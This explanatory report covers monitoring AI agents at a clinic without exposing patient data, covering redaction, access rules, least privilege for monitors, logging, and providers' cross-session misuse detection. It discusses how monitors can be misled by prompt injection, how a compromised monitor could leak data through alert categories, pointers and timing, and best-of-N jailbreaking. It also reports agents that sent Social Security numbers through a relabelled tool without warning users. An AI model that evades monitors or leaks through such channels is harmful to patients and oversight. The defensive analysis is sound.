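Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations the monitor catches and the share of harmless runs it clears. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Redaction can lower TV but never raise it. If full masking makes the two chart traces identical, TV is 0 and even the best possible monitor has a balanced accuracy of 50%. In practice, the chart might still contain clues, such as a different age, so TV would rarely fall to 0.

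Consistent placeholders work only if the software recognises which mentions refer to the same person. If "Maria Lopez" and "Ms Lopez" get different labels, the monitor raises a false alarm about a mismatch. If two patients are both called Maria Lopez, they may share a label, and the monitor misses a real mix-up. The detector may also miss names. At the 12.3% rate in Agyemang and colleagues' test, it would miss at least one of two mentions about 23% of the time if its misses were independent. If it missed only one, the transcript would show a real name in one place and "Patient_1" in another, which leaks the name and breaks the comparison. The clinic could avoid many of these errors by assigning labels from the patient numbers in its database, since the database identifies whose chart the tool returned.

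Even a deleted log can become harder to judge if the software masks every date. A clinic may routinely delete logs that are more than a year old, and without dates, that looks the same as deleting yesterday's log to hide a mistake. The software could instead replace each date with its distance from the day of the run, such as "1 day earlier". It could also keep people's roles, so that the monitor can tell whether the request to delete the log came from the clinic's manager or from an insurer's email.

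### Working out who a redacted text is about

Language models have made it much easier to identify people from text that doesn't name them. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit to generate 822 interviews about using AI at work. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then told models to identify each person using up to ten web searches. The five most accurate set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three open models did so in 15% to 28% without any search, so cutting off a model's internet access would not remove the risk.

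The models' confidence was also a good guide to whether they were right. In the six strongest set-ups with search, 89% to 97% of the names that a model gave with high confidence were correct. An attacker with thousands of redacted traces could therefore ignore the doubtful matches.

Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 of the interviews, testing 12 set-ups on each.

| Version of the interview | Average share identified |
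|---|---|
| As originally redacted | 75.1% |
| Remaining named entities masked | 62.0% |
| Masked and paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Passages useful to attackers removed | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

After masking, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters and left in details such as a job, a project and a period of time, which can identify somebody without a name. Replacing details with false ones worked best, but it would be risky in a monitored trace because the monitor might mistake a replacement for an error by the agent. The team trained a small open model on records of earlier attacks to find the passages useful to attackers. This approach is probably more promising for the clinic, though the team has not tested it on other groups of people or on new attackers.

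These percentages would be too high for ordinary patients. Wen and Li chose people who had published a lot about themselves, and at least one set-up had already solved each of the 143 interviews. Earlier work cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) found that even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. But somebody with the clinic's appointment calendar could identify patients without searching the web.

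Consistent placeholders make this kind of identification easier because they put everything about one patient under one label. Assigning new placeholders for each run, as SlotGuard does for each session, limits the details under each label to those in a single trace.

### Filtering by need to know

A filter could choose which details to remove based on whether the recipient needs them, rather than whether they are personal. In *MINIM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for agents that send a description of the user's screen to a model run by another company. Suppose a user asks for help with an email while a login code is visible in a notification. A tool that masks personal details might remove both the code and the email's contents, although the agent needs the contents for the task.

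MINIM's small local model scores every element on the screen from 0 to 10 for sensitivity, and again for necessity to the current task. Fixed rules then determine what to send.

- If necessity is below 1, MINIM removes the element.
- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is at least 5, it keeps the element but replaces the sensitive value with a placeholder.
- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is below 5, it sends the element unchanged.

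The team tested MINIM on 662 pairs of a web page and a task, with invented passwords, codes and notifications added to the pages. MINIM preserved 94.9% of the elements critical to the task. It reduced exposure of sensitive material irrelevant to the task to 10.1% of the full page's level.

The clinic couldn't simply put this filter in front of its monitor, because misbehaviour often involves doing something the task doesn't require. Answering an insurer doesn't require deleting a log, so a filter that scores what is necessary for the agent's task might hide the deletion. It might also remove Marta Lopez's chart as irrelevant to a request about Maria.

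A version for monitoring would have to score how necessary each detail is for answering the monitor's question, such as "Did the agent send the right patient's record to a permitted recipient?" For that question, the monitor would need the patient labels, the recipient and the kind of document, but not the diagnoses. The filter would be safer if it removed details only from what tools return and kept every action the agent took. A different question, such as whether the email disclosed more than the insurer had asked for, would require filtering the same trace differently.

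Yu and colleagues have not tested such a version. Their exposure measure also counts only material the task does not need. When they sent the sensitive but necessary values in full, measured exposure rose only from 10.10% to 10.14%. A monitor may need a lot of sensitive material, so the clinic would have to count that too. They also do not cover attackers who plant instructions in the text, and they warn that people could misuse the filter to hide information from oversight. If an attacker could make the filter treat a harmful step as irrelevant, the monitor would not see that step.

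### Measuring detection and exposure together

To test whether redaction makes violations harder to detect, the clinic could run the same monitor on raw and redacted copies of the same traces. The traces would involve only invented patients and include both harmless runs and runs with known violations. For each version, the clinic would set the monitor's threshold to give a false alarm rate of, say, 1%, and then compare the share of violations caught.

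If the false alarm rate isn't held fixed, a monitor confused by placeholders might flag more transcripts, harmless ones included, and appear to have improved. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) notes that safety monitors often favour sensitivity already.

The clinic should also report each kind of violation separately. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of all violations in raw traces, and full masking makes wrong charts indistinguishable from right ones. At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor would then catch only 1% of the wrong charts. If these made up 5% of the violations in the test, the overall detection rate would fall only from 90% to about 86%, which could easily look acceptable.

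The clinic could measure exposure by planting marker values in the traces, such as an invented patient's unusual name and chart number, and searching for them in everything the system produces, including the redacted trace and the monitor's explanations, alerts and logs. An exact search would miss rewordings, as it did in Huang and colleagues' test, so someone should also read a sample.

To be 95% confident that a monitor's false alarm rate was no higher than the 0.009% in the hospital example, the clinic would need to test it on about 33,000 harmless runs without a single false alarm.

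No published experiment seems to have done all of this. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) comes close. It compares SealCall, a privacy-preserving auditor of agents' actions, with two simple statistical classifiers. One classifier received the same input as SealCall, and the other used word frequencies and additional features.

| Method | Unsafe sends caught | False alarms on sends | Unsafe writes caught | False alarms on writes |
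|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall | 89.6% | 26.0% | 92.9% | 28.4% |
| Classifier with the same input | 93.9% | 27.4% | 99.5% | 12.2% |
| Classifier with word frequencies | 96.9% | 41.1% | 98.9% | 20.3% |

For actions that send something, the classifier with word frequencies caught the most misbehaviour but also raised far more false alarms, so these figures cannot show which method is better. For actions that write something, the classifier with the same input caught more than SealCall and raised fewer false alarms. All the false alarm rates are much too high for a hospital that wants to spare its patients from inspection.

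In the same work, rewording a task hardly changed SealCall's accuracy. But in 80 invented situations where the right verdict depended on how an action related to the policy, SealCall almost never got both the allowed and the forbidden version right. This result is more worrying for the wrong-chart problem, because whether it is right to send a chart also depends on how facts relate, namely whether the chart belongs to the person the insurer asked about.

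*When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) runs the same analysis on original and redacted transcripts. Its method identifies which of several agents wrote each part of a text, and replacing names and email addresses with generic labels made almost no difference to the results. That is reassuring for investigators who want to know which agent did something, but the experiment did not test whether they could tell that the action was wrong.

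*AgentPrivArena* measures how often agents leak data and how much an auditor can prevent. It gave five models 389 tasks using working email, chat and calendar software filled with invented records. Without protection, the agents disclosed information they should not have in 46.8% of tasks. An auditor that listed who was sending what to whom, then allowed each disclosure, made it less specific or blocked it, reduced this to 17.8% and left the agents' work about as helpful. An auditor that looked only for personal identifiers reduced it to 26.5%, which suggests that a detail's category is a poor guide to whether sending it is wrong.

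This auditor read everything the agents read, including about three quarters of the 1,175 facts that the tasks marked as protected. The results therefore show what an auditor can do with full access, but not how much worse it would do with a redacted copy. Every task also contained something to protect, so the results cannot show how often the auditor would interfere with ordinary work.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. Three agents carried out 12 office tasks, such as welcoming new employees from files that also contained passwords and health information. A language model read each full trace and scored correctness and safety separately. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and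 the institute. In one security task, the agents met at least 97% of the correctness criteria, but only 10% of runs were fully safe.

The model that scored these traces also saw them in full, but its instructions would suit a test of redaction because they consist of narrow factual questions, such as whether any email contained an API key. One task requires the agent to send different facts about the same customer to two companies, so a redacted trace would have to preserve who received what. The institutes could redact the traces from their 720 runs and have the same model score them again. They would also need people to label which runs were unsafe, because Baek and colleagues found that the model sometimes misinterpreted what had happened.

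## Who may open a monitor's records, and what may the monitor itself do?

Someone will occasionally need to read an unredacted trace, however well the clinic redacts its records. For example, a reviewer who sees "Patient_1" and "Patient_2" cannot tell whether the clinic has registered the same woman twice. The clinic has to decide who may open which parts of a trace, for how long and with whose agreement. It also has to restrict what the monitor may do, because the monitor reads far more traces than any reviewer.

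### Rules for people

Role-based access control gives permissions to jobs instead of individuals. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes it as standard in finance, health care and cloud computing, where each role has a set of permissions approved in advance. The clinic might let reviewers open flagged traces, engineers see tool calls and error messages, and a privacy officer see who has opened what. When a reviewer changes jobs, the clinic ends their access by removing them from the role.

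Roles alone are too coarse for traces, because any reviewer could open any flagged trace, including a neighbour's. Attribute-based access control adds conditions about the person, the record and the circumstances. For example, the clinic's system might open a trace only if

- the person is a reviewer,
- the system has assigned this case to that person,
- the person does not work in the department that treats the patient, and
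- less than 30 minutes have passed since the case was opened.

The time limit makes this just-in-time access, which begins when somebody needs it and ends automatically. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026), part of the US government's rules for cloud services, recommends controlling access to logs through a combination of roles, attributes and just-in-time access, depending on how sensitive the data is. It marks this item as optional.

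Per-case access greatly reduces the number of traces a thief could open with a reviewer's stolen account. The hospital group in the earlier example stores three million traces. If its reviewers could open all of them at any time, the thief could too. If the system assigns one case at a time and each takes five minutes, a thief who used the account for an eight-hour shift could open only 96. This works only if reviewers cannot assign cases to themselves. Per-case access also makes snooping harder, since a curious reviewer could see a neighbour's trace only if the monitor flagged it and the system happened to assign it to that reviewer.

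The hospital could require a second person's approval to open the most revealing material. The approver should see the reason for the request and a list of the fields, but not their contents, so that approval doesn't expose the material to another person. If all 1,009 traces flagged each day needed a one-minute approval, approvers would spend almost 17 hours a day on them. They would probably become as careless as users who click through an agent's permission prompts. If reviewers could close 95% of cases without the most revealing material, approvers would get about 50 requests a day and have time to read them.

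If an agent starts cancelling operations at three in the morning, a reviewer may need the whole trace immediately, without waiting for approval. Emergency access lets the reviewer open it after giving a reason, alerts the privacy officer at once and requires a review on the next working day. Hospitals have a similar arrangement for patients' charts, known as "breaking the glass". Emergency access protects patients only if somebody carries out the review. If reviewers use it every week because ordinary approvals are slow, the clinic should speed up those approvals.

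The clinic also needs a log of who opens traces. Each entry should give the person, the time, the case number, the fields opened and the reason, but not the contents. A program can compare these entries with the list of assigned cases and raise an alarm if somebody opened a trace without an assigned case, so nobody has to read the trace to detect snooping. The people whose activity appears in the log must not be able to change it. GovTech's *Logging and Monitoring*, a set of controls for Singapore's government systems, recommends granting only read access to logs as far as possible. GovTech also advises storing logs in a different system from the one that produced them.

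An administrator who can copy the disk can bypass all these rules, unless the customer keeps the storage and its keys out of that administrator's reach.

### One flagged run, from alert to closure

Suppose the clinic's agent again attaches Marta Lopez's chart to a reply about Maria Lopez. A monitor on the clinic's own machine reads the draft and raises an alert, and a separate program holds the email. The clinic could then handle the case as follows.

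| Step | Person | What the person sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reviewer on duty | "Wrong person's record", severity 3 of 4, a case number | Names, recipient, all text |
| First look | The same reviewer, for 30 minutes | The agent's actions with placeholders: a request about Patient_1, and Patient_2's chart attached to an email to northway.example | Names, contents of the chart |
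| Request for more | Privacy officer | The reviewer's reason, and a request for both patients' names, dates of birth and patient numbers | The values of those fields |
| Identity check | Reviewer | Those six values | Diagnoses, medication, relatives |
| Correction | Clerk who deals with insurers | The held email and both charts, which the clerk could already open | The reviewer's notes |
| Repair | Engineer | The database search, the number of results and the agent's choice, with placeholders | Who the patients are |
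| Closure | Privacy officer | The outcome, chosen from a fixed list, and the log of who opened which fields | The rest of the trace |

The dates of birth differ, so the reviewer knows these are two different women and confirms the alert. The reviewer never reads Marta's chart, even though it nearly leaked. The engineer can reproduce the fault with two invented patients who share a surname.

This first look works for an alert about a wrong chart, but not for every kind of alert. If the monitor flagged an email for possibly disclosing more than the insurer had asked for, the reviewer would have to read the email and the request straight away. The clinic should therefore decide what the reviewer sees first for each category of alert.

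Reviewers in a hurry might also dismiss a case instead of asking the privacy officer for more information. The clinic could have a second reviewer examine a sample of dismissed cases in more detail, although this would expose those patients' data to another person. In a small clinic, one person may have to do several of these jobs. If the reviewer is also the privacy officer, they would be approving their own requests, so the clinic would need someone from outside to approve them.

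### The monitor as a privileged account

The hospital group's monitor reads 100,000 traces a day, about a thousand times as many as one reviewer, so misuse of its account could expose the most patients. The usual protection is least privilege, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) defines as giving an entity only the privileges it needs for its stated function. Least privilege is much easier to apply to a monitor, which only has to read a trace and return a verdict, than to an agent that uses a browser, because nobody knows in advance which sites and files the agent will need.

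The monitor should have read-only access to traces. If it could edit or delete them, anyone who took control of it could destroy the evidence of an attack. The monitor doesn't need write access even to stop an email, because it can return the verdict "hold" and a simple program can then hold the email.

The monitor should also have no credentials. The clinic's software can pass it each trace, so it doesn't need a password for the trace store or the patient database. The security scanner in the March attack on LiteLLM was dangerous because it could reach credentials.

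Without an outside connection, the monitor cannot send a chart to anyone, even if someone has planted malicious code in it. A monitor that uses a model run by another company needs such a connection, so the clinic would have to run the model itself or accept that the other company can read the charts.

Finally, the monitor should only fill in a fixed form, choosing each value from a list, and a program should discard anything else the monitor writes. All these restrictions matter more because a trace may contain text intended to influence the monitor. Practitioners ranked this type of attack, called prompt injection, as the top security risk for LLM applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

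Designers of secure agents already use similar restrictions. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a two-model pattern in which untrusted text goes only to a model that has no tools and answers questions from a plan fixed in advance. In *Trident* (2026), the model that reads untrusted data starts afresh for every question and must answer in a fixed form, and a program that is not a language model checks every answer. Starting afresh would also keep details from one patient's trace out of a monitor's verdict on another's, but the monitor could not notice misuse spread over several runs.

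The clinic can also limit what the monitor reads. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes creating a separate agent for each task, with a filter that gives it only the data the task needs. The clinic could similarly give one monitor the recipients and attachment counts, and another the emails' text. But neither monitor could then detect a mismatch between an email's text and its recipients or attachment count.

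These restrictions reduce what a monitor can leak, but they do not improve its judgement. An attacker can still mislead it into returning "no problem".

### How much an alert reveals

Suppose the form offers 16 categories and four severities. The monitor can then send 16 × 4 = 64 different alerts, so the category and severity together convey at most

log₂(16 × 4) = 6 bits.

Identifying one of the clinic's 5,000 patients takes log₂(5,000), or about 12.3 bits. Even an attacker with full control of the monitor could not identify a patient through the category and severity of a single alert, but could do so with three alerts, which together convey up to 18 bits. The program that receives the alerts should therefore accept only one per run. This slows a leak but cannot prevent one spread over several runs. At the hospital group, the categories and severities of 1,009 alerts could convey about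 6,000 bits a day, enough for about 750 characters of plain text.

If the monitor may write an explanation in its own words, it can send 750 characters in a single alert. This can expose private data even when no one is attacking the system. A helpful explanation might say that the agent attached Marta Lopez's chart, which mentions depression, to a reply about Maria Lopez. Everyone who sees the list of alerts would then learn about Marta's depression.

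The number of bits doesn't measure how harmful an alert is. The category "HIV result sent to employer" fits within the six bits, but it would seriously harm the patient if a reader could work out whose run it was. Categories should therefore describe the failure, such as "wrong recipient", not the medical information involved.

The time of an alert can reveal more than its category and severity do. A day has 1,440 minutes, so a time given to the minute conveys up to 10.5 bits. If the clinic's agent sends 40 emails to insurers in an eight-hour day, they are 12 minutes apart on average, and the time alone will usually identify the email. Somebody with access to the mailbox could then find the patient. If the clinic gave only the hour, there would be about five possible emails. A program could also hold routine alerts and release them once an hour, which would prevent an attacker who controlled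 the monitor from sending signals through small delays. Urgent alerts would still have to go out immediately.

Each alert also has to identify the run that somebody should examine. A random case number is safest, provided that a separate program assigns it, since the monitor could otherwise hide information in the number. An alert that names the clerk who started the run could damage the clerk's reputation even if it was a false alarm. An attacker who saw the clinic's alerts could also learn which tricks the monitor catches. OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021), part of a list of common security failures in web applications, warns that making alerts visible to users or attackers can leak information.

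A reviewer who gets no explanation from the monitor may end up reading more private data. If the alert contains only "wrong person's record", the reviewer has to search the trace for the reason and may see details that the explanation would have left out. The reviewer also has a harder time recognising the monitor's mistakes, such as treating a patient's maiden and married names as two people.

The monitor could instead point to two steps of the trace, such as the insurer's request and the attachment. In a run of 20 steps, each pointer adds about 4.3 bits, which brings the total to 14.6. The reviewer can then go straight to the mismatch. But identifying a patient takes only 12.3 bits, so an attacker who controlled the monitor could now identify one with a single alert. The clinic could also store a written explanation with the trace, under the same access rules, so that the reviewer would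 see it after opening the case but never in the list of alerts.

### Auditing on the user's own machine

A monitor that reports only to the agent's user usually exposes the data to no one new, because the user can already see it. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents such a monitor, which runs on the user's machine and checks whether an agent handles personal data as a written privacy policy allows.

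Before the agent starts, four language models read the policy. Each lists the types of data it covers, how the company collects them, for what purpose, who may receive them and how long the company may keep them. AudAgent keeps the types of data that at least three of the models found. If each model is right with probability α, independently of the others, and *m* out of *M* models include an entry, the probability that the entry is correct is

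1 / (1 + ((1 − α) / α)^(2*m* − *M*)).

With α = 0.8 and three votes out of four, this is 94%. The true figure is probably lower, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Zheng and colleagues call the independence assumption idealised.

While the agent works, AudAgent reads the traffic between the agent's control program, its language model and its tools. Presidio, the detector that Kahani and colleagues also tested, marks personal details without sending them anywhere. AudAgent then matches each detail to a broader term in the policy, such as "contact information" for an email address. It checks whether the policy allows that use. The user can watch the results in a browser window, where violations appear in red, or let AudAgent block the violations.

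In one test, a user asked an agent based on Claude to search for a friend called Bob and save a fuller contact profile. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the agent to collect and process Bob's details. AudAgent detected a violation only because the user had added a rule against sending personal email addresses to outside tools. A clinic that checked its agent only against the provider's policy might therefore catch very few violations.

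Zheng and colleagues also tested four agents with US Social Security numbers. All four refused to enter a number into a web search tool. The researchers then presented the same tool as one for saving files. The agents based on Claude and Gemini used it without warning the user, the DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. With AudAgent's built-in rule against collecting or disclosing these numbers, the researchers could block every attempt. The test used models available in 2025, so current agents may behave differently, but a fixed rule doesn't depend on which model the agent uses.

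AudAgent's detection of personal details was much less reliable in general.

| Test set (100 texts each) | Personal details found | Marked details that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts involving personal data | 75% | 86% |
| Presidio's own research samples | 52% | 64% |

The tool was fast enough for everyday use. It added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds per task for the three agents the researchers could time, plus an average of 3.7 seconds at startup.

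Some of AudAgent's checks are weaker than they sound. It treats data as relevant to a task if the agent uses that data again later, so Marta's chart would count as relevant because the agent attached it to an email. It estimates how long data is kept from how long a detail keeps appearing in the trace, which does not show how long the provider stores its own copy. The language model may still run in the cloud, where its provider receives the prompts. AudAgent also leaves the user in charge, which suits a person who wants to control a personal agent, but the clinic would need another safeguard against a clerk who ignored the warnings or deliberately misused the agent.

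### What should go into the log?

OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used guidance on software security. Version 1.0 of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a set of testable requirements, includes a chapter on monitoring and logging. A March 2026 draft of that chapter, *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, starts from data minimisation. By default, an organisation should log details such as the time, the user, the model version, a digest of the input and the safety filter's decision, but not the prompt or the response. It should log full content only after detecting a security event, or with the user's explicit consent and a documented legal basis. The draft also calls for automatic redaction before logging and for restricting access to an agent's reasoning to authorised users.

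GitLab's *LLM logging*, a guide for the software company's developers, similarly bars them from logging complete prompts containing user data unless they have explicit permission. A switch controls the logging of sensitive data for individual users.

Logging content only after an alert would miss earlier content that the reviewer needs. If the monitor notices the wrong chart at step 17, the reviewer also needs the insurer's request from step 2. The clinic would have to keep the whole trace temporarily and delete it at the end of the run if the monitor had not flagged anything. At its highest level, the draft also calls for detecting attacks spread over several messages that look harmless individually, which requires keeping the messages or some summary of them. The digest of the input would also need a salt.

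Records of agents' actions conflict more with minimisation. *Consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12* (Rico Komenda, 2026) moved 12 requirements from other parts of the OWASP standard into its logging chapter. One covers audit records that include the agent's identity, what it was authorised to do, the parameters of its actions and the outcomes. For an email, the parameters may include the subject and the text, which the draft's general rule would leave out. The clinic could record projections and a salted digest instead, but an assessor would have to decide whether that satisfied the requirement.

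Some logging frameworks ask for much more. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, argue that nobody can properly investigate an agent without seeing how its reasoning led to its actions. Their software records

- the agent's internal operations, with their timing and summaries of their inputs and results;
- the raw prompts, the model's answers and any reasoning text it can extract;
- the agent's contacts with websites, databases and files, including web addresses, headers and database queries.

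At the clinic, the second item could put Maria's whole chart in the log if the agent had included it in a prompt. The third could include passwords and keys, as in LiteLLM's guardrail flaw. AgentTrace links all these records and can send them to a central monitoring system as well as a local file, which would help an investigator but also create two copies of the private data. AlSayyad and colleagues give no rules for redaction, access or deletion, and do not measure how much the extra records improve detection.

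The best argument for a complete record is that nobody can question the agent afterwards. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that a company can ask a human programmer about a change months later, whereas an agent's session ends. They want the session log to be as complete as possible, with prompts, reasoning, tool inputs and results. Their proposed system would store the log out of the agent's reach and sign a statement containing the log's digest. The signature can show that nobody has altered the record, but not that the record is complete or true. They describe the design but don't report a working system. Their main example is an agent that writes software, and such an agent's logs usually contain much less about other people than a clinic's logs do.

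A partial record can still be useful for an investigation. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, aims to let auditors reconstruct the chain from the user's intention to the agent's action, including who authorised each step. The clinic could do much of this with the clerk's identity, the approvals and the sequence of tool calls. It would need the text only for cases such as a hidden instruction.

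The clinic could therefore keep records of actions for a long time but full traces only briefly, and allow access to full traces only for individual cases. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* says security teams typically need quickly searchable logs for 90 to 180 days. If the hospital group kept full traces for 180 days instead of 30, it would store 18 million instead of three million.

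## Can a provider detect misuse across many sessions without keeping the conversations?

The clinic can delete its own traces after a few days, but the company that runs the model may still hold a copy. Providers watch their customers' traffic for misuse, such as attempts to hack other companies or develop biological weapons. For qualifying business customers, software used to check each request as it arrived, and the provider then discarded it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both decided this was not enough for their most capable models, but they disagreed at first about who should hold the conversations.

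### Misuse that no single session reveals

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

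Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95%.

Attackers can also divide the work between agents. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation that Anthropic documented in September. In that operation, which targeted roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

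A thief may also use a reputable customer's account. Someone who stole the clinic's API key might ask for help scanning another company's network. Security staff make such requests every day, but one would be very odd coming from the clinic, whose agent only writes to insurers. A monitor can detect this only if it has information about what the agent normally does.

A system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). How much it has to keep depends on the misuse. Suppose a classifier finds 2% of an ordinary user's requests slightly suspicious, and 30% of an attacker's (both rates are invented). Used on single requests, it would wrongly flag one in every 50 harmless ones. But a monitor that counted the suspicious requests in each batch of 100 and raised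 an alert at ten would catch practically every batch from an attacker and flag only about one harmless batch in 29,000, while storing only a counter. This assumes that an ordinary user's suspicious requests are scattered at random, which may not be true of someone like a security consultant, whose whole working day might look suspicious.

A counter would not be enough for Houze's example, because the monitor has to store at least the topics of the two conversations. If the attacker switches accounts, the monitor also has to link the accounts. And a counter records only what somebody decided in advance to count, so it would not help find earlier cases of a new kind of attack.

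### What does zero data retention promise?

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's commitment not to keep prompts and outputs after processing a request. OpenAI also promises in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its personnel cannot review the content and that it won't train models on business customers' data unless those customers agree.

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the AI consultancy Convective, points out two limits in the wording of OpenAI's zero data retention promise. It is offered to "eligible" customers, so a clinic has to qualify for it. The promise about access covers only "personnel", so automated systems still process the content.

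By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. Zero data retention (ZDR) requires OpenAI's approval and covers only some functions. OpenAI's API for agents is not covered, and it keeps stored data until the customer deletes it. A clinic that wanted ZDR would therefore have to run the agent loop itself and call the model through an API that qualifies. If the agent uses tools on another company's server, that company's retention policy applies to the data the agent sends there.

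OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, even under ZDR, because the law requires it to report them.

### From a 30-day rule to customer storage

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. These were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. The change affected only organisations that had ZDR, because Anthropic already kept other customers' conversations.

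Under the rule, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system had flagged it. A log that the reviewers couldn't alter recorded every access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

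Customers objected anyway. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that they were concerned about how Anthropic would store and review their information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that gives sensitive data to another company may have to notify all of its own customers and update its contracts. It adds that many businesses also work under strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

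Anthropic defended the rule in an August risk report quoted by Axios. The company expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not adopt it, but considered it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

On 19 August, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across related interactions without giving OpenAI's employees access to the content. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Bloomberg named Microsoft and Databricks among the early testers, and the Wall Street Journal described the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

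On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the monitoring but lets customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic had developed EFS with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, it offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1.

This interim offer is hard to reconcile with the argument for the June rule. If stored conversations are essential for detecting the most sophisticated attacks, Anthropic has been monitoring these customers without an essential tool. It may have considered these customers unlikely attackers, and its real-time classifiers still check their requests. But Anthropic's stated reasons for keeping data include the theft of business customers' credentials, which can happen even to a well-run bank.

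Both systems are now in use. Convective reports that OpenAI began rolling out PSP in phases on 22 September. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that EFS had entered public beta. EFS works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and Pogorelec expects support for Microsoft's Foundry soon.

The 30-day rule is still Anthropic's default for these models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models subject to the rule, which now include Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For a limited time, eligible customers can still use ZDR with the Fable models for their own internal applications.

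OpenAI's position also has an exception. It may tell a particular customer in writing that a model is no longer available with ZDR, and can then keep the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure under an arrangement called Private Retention with PSP. Each company therefore now has a way to monitor conversations that the customer stores and a way to store conversations itself.

### One request, step by step

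Suppose the clinic uses an OpenAI model under ZDR with PSP. Its agent sends the model an insurer's email and Maria Lopez's chart, and the model drafts a reply. OpenAI's announcement and Convective's account of its setup guide describe the following steps.

1. OpenAI's existing safety systems check this interaction on its own.
2. If a classifier refers the interaction for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it, PSP encrypts the prompt and the response.
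3. PSP writes the encrypted record to the clinic's own Amazon or Microsoft storage, where it expires after 30 days. The clinic must not set its storage to delete the record earlier.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
5. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
6. If they find one, the clinic receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.
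7. The clinic investigates in its own systems, and may share content with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

If the clinic adds its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record. In OpenAI's general arrangement for such keys, the customer's key never enters OpenAI's systems. The customer gives OpenAI a limited role that can ask the customer's cloud provider to encrypt or decrypt data. Under such an arrangement, the clinic could withdraw this permission, but the monitor could then no longer read the records.

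The second step protects Maria's privacy, because most requests like this one should leave no record, but it may also weaken detection. Misuse spread over several sessions can consist of requests that look harmless individually, so a classifier might not refer any of them, and the monitor would then have only the randomly sampled requests. If PSP selected each request independently with a probability of 5% (an invented figure), it would store both of the questions in Houze's example only once in 400 cases. An attack with 100 such requests would leave at least two records 96% of the time. OpenAI could improve these odds by sampling whole sessions or by sampling more from accounts it already suspects.

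EFS appears to store more. Pogorelec describes organisations keeping their inputs and outputs in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including offensive cyber or biological work and stolen credentials. When the systems find something, they create a "Safety Case", which the clinic's security staff can download or feed into the software that collects their other alerts. A Safety Case doesn't include prompts or responses, so the staff would have to look up the conversations themselves.

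On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the EFS monitor, and the data stays in that company's environment. A clinic that already keeps its charts with Amazon or Google would therefore not have to trust another company with its stored conversations.

### Who holds the content, and who can read it?

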